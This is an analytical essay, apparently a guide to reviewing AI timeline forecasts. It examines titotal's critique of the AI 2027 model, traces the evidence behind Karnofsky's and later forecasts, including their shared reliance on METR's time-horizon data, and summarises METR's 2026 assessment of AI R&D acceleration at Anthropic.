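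titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, then found the forecasters' ranges in a table elsewhere in the write-up, withdrew the word and apologised. The milder complaint survives, because a reader could easily take a judgement for a calculation. The episode is also a reason to let the forecaster read a draft and to keep correcting the review after publication, as titotal did.

The label "exponential" caused a similar misunderstanding. The model applied the speed-up from AI research to every curve, so even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially. Those runs therefore did not provide a cautious forecast for readers who rejected accelerating growth.

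The authors had also widely shared a graph in which a smooth curve rose through METR's data points towards a superhuman coder in 2027. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph left out the two earliest AI systems in METR's data, and the version on the *AI 2027* website showed the newest system at 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15. When titotal kept asking which settings had produced the curve, Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced it at all. Lifland then plotted real runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, compared them with the graph, and agreed that it wasn't representative. This matters because people had been adding new AI systems to the graph and treating a good fit as support for the forecast.

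### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

titotal's central objection concerns the superexponential curve, and it needs only school algebra. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 90% of that (4.05 months), the third 90% of that (about 3.6), and so on. The time taken by the first *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, which is ten times the first doubling time. The count starts in March 2025, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number.

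An infinity outside the range of interest need not trouble anyone, since the program stops once it reaches the required horizon. The trouble is what happens on the way there. The table shows the wait until a horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours), before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
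| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

With a constant doubling time, starting from 15 nanoseconds delays the result by more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve the delay is eight months, because the extra doublings come first and push all the later ones into the part of the curve where a doubling takes days. So the measured horizon, the model's main piece of data, has little influence on the date. The required horizon also has little influence. Lifland's requirement was about 80 times Jurkovic's, which would separate their dates by 28 months on the exponential curve but separates them by less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

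The date depends on the first doubling time divided by the percentage reduction. At a 5% reduction the limit is 90 months, at 10% it is 45, and at 15% it is 30. The April 2025 version of the model used 10% in every superexponential run, with no range around it and no explanation for the choice.

A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond start in the actual program. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, which got a lot of attention, but the median was 2035, compared with 2027 in the published version. Fewer than half the runs used the superexponential curve, and the rest responded to the absurd input as they should. The test therefore discredits the curve but only partly undermines the forecast. A reviewer who reports the peak without the median repeats the confusion between mode and median that was common in coverage of *AI 2027*.

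Lifland answered tests like this one by arguing that a forecaster who believed AI could manage only nanosecond tasks should also give a much lower probability to superexponential growth, because the reasons for expecting it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means the formula doesn't respond to the data, so the forecaster has to reset the probability by hand.

The stated reasons for expecting superexponential growth were weak. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months in 2024–25, half the long-run figure, but that estimate rested on few data points, and the speed-up could have been a one-time gain from training AI to act as an agent. The authors also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because an amateur following tutorials can do a week-long job, but a year-long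 job needs somebody with experience, and an AI would have far less material to learn that from. In a footnote, the authors raised the idea that superhuman AI should eventually have an infinite horizon, though they weren't sure it would.

The last reason was mistaken. The authors noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, and counted this as a sign of acceleration. But if older models came out seven months after training and newer ones come out after one month, the release dates are closer together than the advances behind them, and the true trend is slower than it looks. The authors withdrew the argument.

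I give the idea of easier doublings more credit than titotal does, but it supports many different curves and doesn't justify choosing 10% in particular.

### Fitting other curves

A reviewer who doubts a curve should fit others to the same data. METR's time-horizon series had only 11 points when titotal fitted two formulas to it, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the superexponential curve, which fitted best when each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before. The second, titotal's own, also accelerates but never reaches infinity. Both fitted the past data about equally well, but for 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

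titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that would justify it, and read off when each one reached the two forecasters' requirements:

| Curve and its story | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
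| titotal's gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a 10-hour horizon | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. Some fit well only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore the early data points, and reasons of that kind are easy to find. The first curve has since failed, because in August 2026 the *AI 2027* authors still expected even the weaker AC milestone to lie in the future. The other five can't be separated by looking harder at the data of early 2025.

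The RE-Bench curve had a related problem. An S-shaped curve levels off at some maximum, which is almost impossible to estimate from early data. The forecast assumed a maximum score of about 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the choice made little difference. But all these values lie above 1.5, the score that the model counted as matching the best human. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach that score. When titotal fitted the maximum to the data, it came out close to the scores that AI had already reached. Lifland replied that this was absurd, since known solutions score 1.0 and better ones are surely possible. He was right to reject that fit, but he had to rely on his knowledge of the tasks because the data hadn't settled the question.

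### Running the model backwards

A model of steady processes should describe the past as well as the future, so titotal ran the model's research speed-up in reverse. In the model, AI was already making progress about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and this multiplier would rise as AI approached the SC milestone. Going back in time, the multiplier should fall towards 1, because researchers without AI work at their normal speed. Instead, it fell to around 0.6 for 2022. titotal calculated that this implied AI progress had become 66% faster in three years. Jurkovic's own estimate, printed in the write-up, was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

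Six months later, AI 2027 disclosed a bug in this part of the program. The code was meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. For a multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. According to AI 2027, the bug made the SC median about nine months earlier. The backward run is consistent with such a bug, since under the intended formula the multiplier can approach 1 but can't drop below it. titotal blamed an unjustified equation and missed the bug, but anyone who investigated the odd result would have been looking in the right part of the program.

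titotal also complained that the model's central curves, once they included the research speed-up, missed METR's historical data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the dispute at length in his newsletter, thought this unfair. The authors expected a feedback loop that was only just beginning, he argued, so nobody should expect a curve describing it to fit the years before. I think that defence works for the shape of the curve and fails for the multiplier, because the authors had stated what they believed about the multiplier's past and their own program contradicted them.

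### The replies

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo on the day the critique appeared, in a comment under titotal's post. They conceded that the graph was misleading, that the argument about release delays was wrong, and that the RE-Bench step should perhaps be removed. They also agreed to clarify the "exponential" label and the source of the RE-Bench dates. They awarded titotal $500 under their bounty programme.

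The forecasters held to their main point, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. A version of the model that Lifland had already revised still put the probability at roughly 25–40%. Even someone who ruled out superexponential growth, apart from AI's effect on research, would get more than 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. Lifland granted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

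They also defended publishing the model. Lifland argued that no timeline model can rest on data alone, that theirs was the "least bad" available, and that publishing it had let titotal find the mistakes. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked titotal for the substance of the critique, disliked the word "bad" in its title, and accepted several of the technical points, especially that the model's inputs needed more uncertainty. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that a flawed estimate with visible reasoning is better than an unexamined hunch. His own median for an SC was well after 2027, though he found 2027 plausible.

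titotal had objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and Ben West asked in the comments which less shoddy models they should use instead. Gregory Lewis answered that they could use a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, and give this one very little weight. Another commenter, JWS, argued that a poor model isn't always better than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. titotal advised choosing plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed, but pointed out that choosing such a plan still requires some idea of how likely the various outcomes are.

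The defenders are right that nobody can avoid having a probability, but it doesn't have to come from this model. Someone who trusts Lifland's judgement can ask him for his median, which was 2030 in April 2025. The model deserves additional trust only to the extent that it does something his judgement can't, such as responding correctly to a new measurement, and the superexponential runs did that badly.

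### What changed, and how much of it was titotal's doing

Over the following year the forecasts moved a long way, first later and then earlier. These are Lifland's, with the reasons he gave at the time or afterwards:

| Date | What moved | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SC in the time-horizon model: August 2027 to February 2029. SC in benchmarks-and-gaps: December 2028 to March 2030 | Changes suggested or inspired by Peter Johnson |
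| July 2025 | His own AGI median: 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence of AI slowing programmers down |
| November 2025 | His own AGI median: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | His own AC median: about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | His own AC median: mid-2030 to January 2030 | New data and two new methods |

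AI 2027 credits all the changes in the first row to Johnson. They are easy to misattribute because the authors made them in May but put them on the website only in June, shortly before titotal's critique appeared. titotal had written most of the critique before seeing the new version. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which alone moved the two medians by 13 and 8 months.

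The July move is the most likely to reflect titotal's influence. AI Futures Project gives two causes for that two-year shift but doesn't say how much each contributed, so the critique could account for anything from very little of it to most of it. That August, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2029 after a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later. The new model simulates a leading company's progress from its chips, its researchers and the growing share of their work that AI does. It uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for full coding automation, and it doesn't use RE-Bench. titotal had argued for dropping RE-Bench, but also for a simpler model with fewer guesses because the data are sparse.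 The new model is more elaborate than the old one and still allows for superexponential growth. It looks to me as though the group had lost confidence in its old model for several reasons, including titotal's critique. I can't find grounds for attributing the three-to-five-year shift to that critique.

The dates then started moving earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because measurements of new AI systems kept to the faster trend. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. This second change was another judgement about the required horizon, the input that had separated Lifland from Jurkovic a year earlier.

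By August the group was describing the problem much as titotal had. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said that perhaps no finite horizon would amount to an AC, and that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different dates. They added two methods that month and preferred the one based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

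The simple version of the programmer method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every *D* months. The wait until the AC milestone is then *D* × log₂((*u\** − 1)/(*u* − 1)), where *u* is the current speed-up and *u\** is the speed-up at the milestone. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's central values as a speed-up of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. Those values require 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and put the milestone in May 2028.

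This formula passes the test that the old curve failed. If programmers today work only 1.2 times as fast with AI, the date moves a year later, to May 2029. If they work 4 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, it moves to autumn 2027. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's figure, adds less than four months. The date now depends heavily on the current speed-up, which can be measured, and only slightly on the requirement, which nobody knows. Measurements of the speed-up disagree, however, and Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 gives a date of 2030. The authors say that time horizons are easier to measure. This is still some progress, because better surveys and experiments can settle the dispute about the current speed-up, which now matters more than the dispute about the curve.

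### Why a broken method leaves the date open

Even if all of titotal's objections are correct, it doesn't follow that the *AI 2027* forecast was too early. Showing that an argument fails removes one reason to believe its conclusion, and what people should then believe depends on their other reasons.

A valid criticism of the model would have moved the two lead forecasters' dates in opposite directions. AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuaded him. Lifland's fell from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected, and to 2031 in April 2025, when he saw the final outputs. If both had discarded the model and returned to their earlier views, Kokotajlo's median would have moved a year earlier and Lifland's as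 much as four years later.

The scenario's date depended on the model even less. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that the team did the timeline work fairly late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The team used the timeline model mainly to explain its reasoning and did not copy the results into the story. A reviewer should therefore ask the forecaster, before opening the code, what date they would give if the model didn't exist. The answer limits how much a purely technical review can change.

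Reviewers can tell whether an objection makes the forecast date earlier or later only if they say what should replace the faulty part. Replacing the superexponential curve with a plain exponential makes the date later, and fixing the interpolation bug makes it nine months later. Raising the share of AI progress that comes from software from 50% to 55%, one of the May corrections, made the date one to three months earlier. Removing the RE-Bench step could move the date either way, depending on what replaces it. The May revision is a good example for reviewers because Lifland listed how many months each change moved the median.

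titotal declined to offer an alternative model, on the grounds that any precise forecast would only encourage overconfidence. It was an honest choice, and it means that the critique contains no counter-case. A reader who finishes it knows that the 2027 date had weaker support than it seemed to, and has no new date to put in its place.

Later events haven't settled the matter. During 2025, the authors' move to later dates seemed to vindicate titotal. But by August 2026 Kokotajlo's AC median was November 2027, within a few months of the original time-horizon model's date for SC, a somewhat harder milestone. He reached that date on different grounds, so it doesn't show that the old model was sound, and the earlier move to later dates hadn't shown that the model's date was wrong.

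The critique also tested fewer of the forecast's assumptions than its length suggests. All six of titotal's curves start from METR's measurements, and titotal acknowledged that most of them assume the trend will continue and that time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to the work of an AI company, the forecast's curve and the alternatives all give the wrong dates, and checking the code would not reveal the error.

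## Tracing the evidence behind the forecast and the challenge

Both titotal's curves and the forecasters' were based on METR's data. Shared evidence like this is easy to miss because neither side has a reason to mention it. A reviewer can find it with a dependency table, which lists each input to the forecast, who produced it, who else relies on it, and whether the challenge also uses it.

A reviewer can trace the evidence in a table by listing every number or claim that would move the forecast date if it were wrong, then following each back to its origin. A citation often leads to another forecast with its own citations, so the reviewer should keep going until they reach a measurement or an acknowledged guess. They should then do the same for the challenge and mark the rows that appear in both. The table should include people as well as data, because three estimates from colleagues who read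 each other's drafts may provide little more evidence than one. Starting with the inputs that move the date most saves time, and a shared input that could change the date by only a week can be ignored.

### A forecast checked against its own sources

In *AI Timelines* (September 2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and had in mind systems that could automate nearly all the work behind scientific and technological progress. He based the forecast on several technical reports and summarised nine in-depth pieces in a table.

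The following June, Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, reviewed the forecast for a contest called the Red Team Challenge and found it reasonable. This is what a dependency table for their review looks like:

| Input | Who produced it | Who else relies on it | Did the red team test the forecast against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence from AI Experts*, a survey of AI researchers | Katja Grace and colleagues | Nobody else on the list | Yes |
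| *Bio Anchors*, on when companies could afford to train a model as capable as a brain | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | Karnofsky, whose own best guesses were similar | Yes |
| *Brain Computation* | Open Philanthropy | *Bio Anchors* | Only through *Bio Anchors* |
| *Semi-informative Priors*, a forecast from how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI | Tom Davidson, Open Philanthropy | Nobody else on the list | Yes |
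| *Human Trajectory*, on long-run economic growth | Open Philanthropy | *Explosive Growth* | No |
| *Explosive Growth*, on whether growth could exceed 30% a year | Open Philanthropy | Nobody else on the list | No |
| *Past AI Forecasts* | Open Philanthropy | Nobody else on the list | No |
| *Hinge* and *Response to Hinge*, on whether this century is unusually important | Authors outside Open Philanthropy | Nobody else on the list | No |

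Six of the nine pieces came from the organisation that Karnofsky helped to run, as he disclosed. They also overlap, since one report on the brain feeds into another and the two reports on growth share much of their analysis. Grilo and Holm compared Karnofsky's numbers with only three pieces because no others gave probabilities for particular years. All three were already on his list.

The most influential source for Karnofsky's forecast, *Bio Anchors*, needed an estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power required for training. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra as saying she did "very little research" on this and relied mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They had retrained only six image-recognition models, and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress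 than that for transformative AI, and even the paper's figure turned out to be too slow.

#### The numbers, and the mistakes in them

Grilo and Holm read the probabilities off each source themselves and found that Karnofsky had reported them correctly, apart from small differences in rounding. They then fitted a curve to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100, and combined the curves in two ways:

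| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Karnofsky's forecast** | over 10% | 50% | 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| *Bio Anchors* | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| *Semi-informative Priors* | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Weighted average of the three curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| The three curves pooled by inverse variance | 8% | 27% | 77% |

Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is higher than every other figure in its column. Grilo and Holm still thought it was reasonable, partly because the curves were less accurate for that year, and they were right. Their figures match curves fitted to the calendar year, as if the wait for AI had begun in the year 0. The survey's curve implies a 17% chance that transformative AI had arrived before 2022. If the same curves are fitted to the number of years after 2022, they give 50%, 54% and 13% for 2060, very close to what the three sources published.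 Karnofsky's forecast therefore agreed with his two main sources better than the review made it appear.

Within hours, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found that the reviewers had also swapped the medians for Cotra's most conservative case (2090) and most aggressive case (2040), and they corrected the mistake. Wildeford also explained that Karnofsky gave the *Bio Anchors* median as 2055 and the reviewers gave it as 2050 because they had rounded the 2053 in Cotra's spreadsheet differently. He warned against averaging her conservative and aggressive cases, since she hadn't defined them as the ends of a formal confidence interval, though the reviewers' curves had used only her best guesses. The text still wrongly describes the timelines in the survey and *Bio Anchors* as "longer" than those in *Semi-informative Priors*, when they are much shorter.

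None of these mistakes overturns the review's conclusion. All of them involve copying or fitting numbers, and a careful reader can find them without knowing anything about AI.

#### What pooling did to the spread

The last row of the table contains a more instructive problem. Inverse-variance pooling gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, so that vague estimates count for less. The pooled estimate has a standard deviation of

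σ_pooled = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²).

The pooled standard deviation is always smaller than the smallest input standard deviation. The fitted curves have standard deviations of about 55 years for the survey, 36 for *Bio Anchors* and 141 for *Semi-informative Priors*, which gives them weights of roughly 30%, 65% and 5%. The pooled curve has a standard deviation of about 30 years.

The narrowing is justified if the three estimates have independent errors, because independent errors partly cancel. But two of the three reports came from one organisation, and both relied on how much computing power AI developers use. If the reports are wrong in the same direction, combining them won't cancel the error. If the errors are fully shared, the pooled estimate should be no narrower than *Bio Anchors* alone. Partly shared errors would justify some narrowing, but less than independent errors would.

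The excess precision matters most for early dates. The survey gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2036 and *Bio Anchors* gives 18%, but pooling the two produces 13%, lower than either. Adding *Semi-informative Priors*, whose fitted curve is centred in the 2220s, moves the middle of the pool from 2070 to 2078 and lowers the chance of arrival by 2036 to 8%. A reader who relied on the pool would therefore think early arrival much less likely than the survey and *Bio Anchors* do, although those two sources have 95% of the weight. The weighted average is safer because it keeps the disagreement between the sources. The reviewers also tried pooling flat curves by keeping only the years that all three allowed. The result was identical to the curve for *Bio Anchors*, the narrowest of the three, so the other two sources had no effect.

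David Roodman's 2020 review of *Bio Anchors*, excerpted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, described another oddity of this kind of pooling. Two estimates that are far apart can produce a pool centred between them, on dates that are unlikely under both. Roodman still favoured pooling in principle for Cotra's rival estimates of the computing power required. A commenter replied that pooling makes sense only for different sources of information about the same thing, and that Cotra's estimates were not such sources. Grilo and Holm's three sources come closer to this, but they still defined the milestone differently. The survey's milestone was machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, while Cotra's was AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year.

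Grilo and Holm described the exercise as a sense check and didn't base their conclusion on the pooled row. But anyone who took that row as the review's best estimate would have been badly misled about the chance of early arrival.

#### Credible reviewers, unread reviews

Grilo and Holm also asked whether anyone competent had checked the reports. They listed the reviewers with their job titles and judged them credible, but said they had not analysed the reviews. Karnofsky had already mentioned that some reviews contained "significant points of disagreement", though he thought none showed a report contradicting a clear consensus.

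At least one of the disagreements was fundamental. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* questioned whether the AI architectures of 2022 would ever scale up to AGI, and whether anyone knew how to search for one that would. Lin was on the list of credible reviewers, and *A review of the Bio Anchors report* dates her review to April 2022, two months before the red team published. A commenter there thought that Lin gave about a 50% chance to the brain having some special architecture that AI researchers couldn't find, while Cotra gave it about 10%. Using the higher probability would make the forecast later.

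Marius Hobbhahn, also on the list, disagreed in the other direction. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he changed Cotra's settings and got a median of about 2036, compared with hers of about 2052. He thought she had underestimated algorithmic progress and that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities like this.

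Two credible reviewers thought the most important source was wrong, for opposite reasons. A dependency table should record what each review found, because the reviewers' job titles show only that the reviews were probably competent.

#### What the review could and couldn't establish

The review established that Karnofsky had read three of his sources accurately and that his forecast could reasonably follow from them. This check improved his post. After seeing an earlier version of the review, he added a note that nobody had reviewed *Past AI Forecasts*. But the review could not establish whether the sources were right, because it tested the forecast only against those sources.

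Less than six weeks later, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a lower bar for the milestone as the most important reason. She had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. Her probability for 2036 rose to 35%, from 18% in the report. The forecast had agreed with *Bio Anchors* in June, but by August it no longer matched Cotra's own view. Grilo and Holm had come close to the issue by asking Karnofsky for a clearer definition of transformative AI, but checking the forecast against the old report couldn't show how much the definition would matter.

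They also had some evidence from outside Karnofsky's list. The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 2055 when he published to 2040 by the end of May 2022. The reviewers used these dates in a separate part of their post, about whether publishing forecasts might speed up a race to build AI, and argued that Karnofsky's 2060 would, if anything, make people expect AI later. They suggested Metaculus as an additional source for the forecast, but didn't examine whether it should change his numbers. Although Metaculus users may have been forecasting an easier milestone, and some had presumably read *Bio Anchors*, the 15-year shift in nine months was the red team's best lead for a counter-case.

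### Ten people and their readers

Reviewers can also trace opinions this way. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) worried that people were treating each other's timelines as independent impressions when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. Someone who hears "around 2040" from a dozen acquaintances will feel surer of it each time, even if all twelve got it from one report.

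A commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, described a case from 2018 in which more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had said so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Tracing a belief to one person doesn't refute it, but Gaensbauer had only one forecaster's judgement to go on, however many people had repeated it.

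In a survey Clarke ran that October, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum named the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the most common answers were the respondents themselves and Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. Clarke then grouped sources whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, and put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and *Bio Anchors* together, so three of the five most-named people were in one group. A respondent who checked Cotra's date against Karnofsky's and found that they agreed would have learned very little, because Karnofsky relied so much on her report.

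The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the respondents chose to take part and nobody knows how well they represent even the users of those two forums. Clarke had expected fewer people to say that they relied on their own view, and suspected that some gave that answer because it sounds good. Another commenter on the 2022 post, Emrik, pointed out that people can defer without noticing. Someone who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may think the reasons convinced them, when they mostly trusted the speaker. If respondents did this, the survey understates how much people defer to the same few sources.

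### One set of measurements behind many forecasts

By 2025 METR's time-horizon data had replaced a report by Cotra as the most widely shared input. An early complaint about *AI 2027*, which titotal also made, was that its timeline model had too little data behind it. The base looks even narrower once the data is traced, because the model's two methods drew on overlapping tasks. One started from time horizons and the other from RE-Bench, both produced by METR, which includes RE-Bench among the tasks from which it calculates time horizons.

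FutureSearch's later dates added little new evidence, because they came from the same model. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) separately gives its forecasters' reasons, which include experiments that take months and companies that put consumer revenue first. Those reasons draw on knowledge that METR's tasks don't provide, and a red team could have made more use of them.

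Other forecasters also started from the time-horizon data. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used METR's newer figures to estimate that horizons were growing tenfold each year, and suggested that AGI might therefore be about three years away. titotal used the data to argue that dates like these had little support. These arguments all rely on METR's measurements, so they are not independent evidence.

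All of them also rely on METR's choices about what to measure and how. Unlike much real work, the tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR bases the length of most tasks on contractors' times. The contractors know less about each task than an employee would know about similar work, so METR thinks these times are probably too long. METR publishes the raw data, which makes the analysis easy to check, but reanalyzing the same runs can't correct for either choice.

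The two methods that the AI Futures forecasters added in August 2026 reduced this dependence without ending it. In AI Futures Project's account of the change, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer "independently". The inputs can be traced as follows:

| Method | What it needs | Where the numbers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Current horizon and how fast it is growing | METR |
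| Speed-up of programmers | Current speed-up | A METR study (1.04 to 1.2 times), a survey of Anthropic's staff (4 times), and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt for AI research work in general (1.7 times) |
| | How fast the speed-up is growing | Surveys of Anthropic's staff, with Kokotajlo partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt |
| Revenue | Growth of the leading company's revenue as AI improves | Mainly Anthropic's revenue, set against the Epoch Capabilities Index |

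The revenue method doesn't use METR's tasks, but METR supplied numbers for the other two methods, and Anthropic was a source for both the speed-up and the revenue figures. The same forecasters chose the settings for all three methods. Kokotajlo said he guessed his settings without working out what dates they would produce. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified speed-up model before choosing his settings for that method.

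### Shared data and shared assumptions

A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 is a good example of an error in shared data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the mistake was in its statistical model and that fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. Everyone who had used those figures, whether to argue for early dates or late ones, had the same error. The effect was small, because a 20% lower horizon sets a forecast back by about a third of a doubling, or one to two months at the usual doubling times.

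The uncertainty in a single measurement can matter much more. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. A forecaster and a critic who both start from the middle of that range can agree on today's horizon and both be wrong by more than half a year.

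Better or separate measurements can expose errors in shared data, but they may not expose a mistaken shared assumption, because both sides will interpret the new numbers in the same way. In a 2023 written dialogue also called *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed sincerely about dates, but both used a model in which the arrival of transformative AI depends mainly on computing power. More accurate figures for chips and spending would have helped them settle their disagreement, but wouldn't have shown whether computing power was the right thing to measure.

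The third participant, Ege Erdil, was more useful for that purpose. According to the summary in *AI Timelines*, he expected many unforeseen problems on the way to transformative AI and thought Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for them. Kokotajlo answered that a measured trend already includes past delays, so it makes no sense to slow it down again for unforeseen problems. That is a good reply if the trend measures everything that has to happen before the milestone. But neither side could tell from the trend itself whether something outside it could hold AI back, and if something could, Erdil's objection still has force.

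A reviewer can look for such premises by asking what could make the forecaster and the critic wrong in the same direction. Each answer should get its own row in the dependency table, even if the column for who produced it stays empty. Tadepalli (2026) found one in the AI Futures Model, which treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in nearly every field as just another research milestone (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*). People who expect later dates often think this step will depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research. We can't determine which view is right by measuring how fast AI research is accelerating.

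## How one report moved many forecasts in November 2026

Forecasters nevertheless moved their dates a long way in November 2026 because of one such measurement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Within two weeks of its release on 5 November, several prominent people had published new and mostly earlier dates, largely in reaction to it.

### What METR examined and found

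Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try those models, so the team relied on records and interviews.

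METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

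The team's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team held this view.

The main evidence that the public can see is a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives three sets of figures for how fast the scores have grown since October 2025:

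| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices about the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The second row deserves more attention than the confidence interval above it. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

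METR offered two interpretations of the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading.

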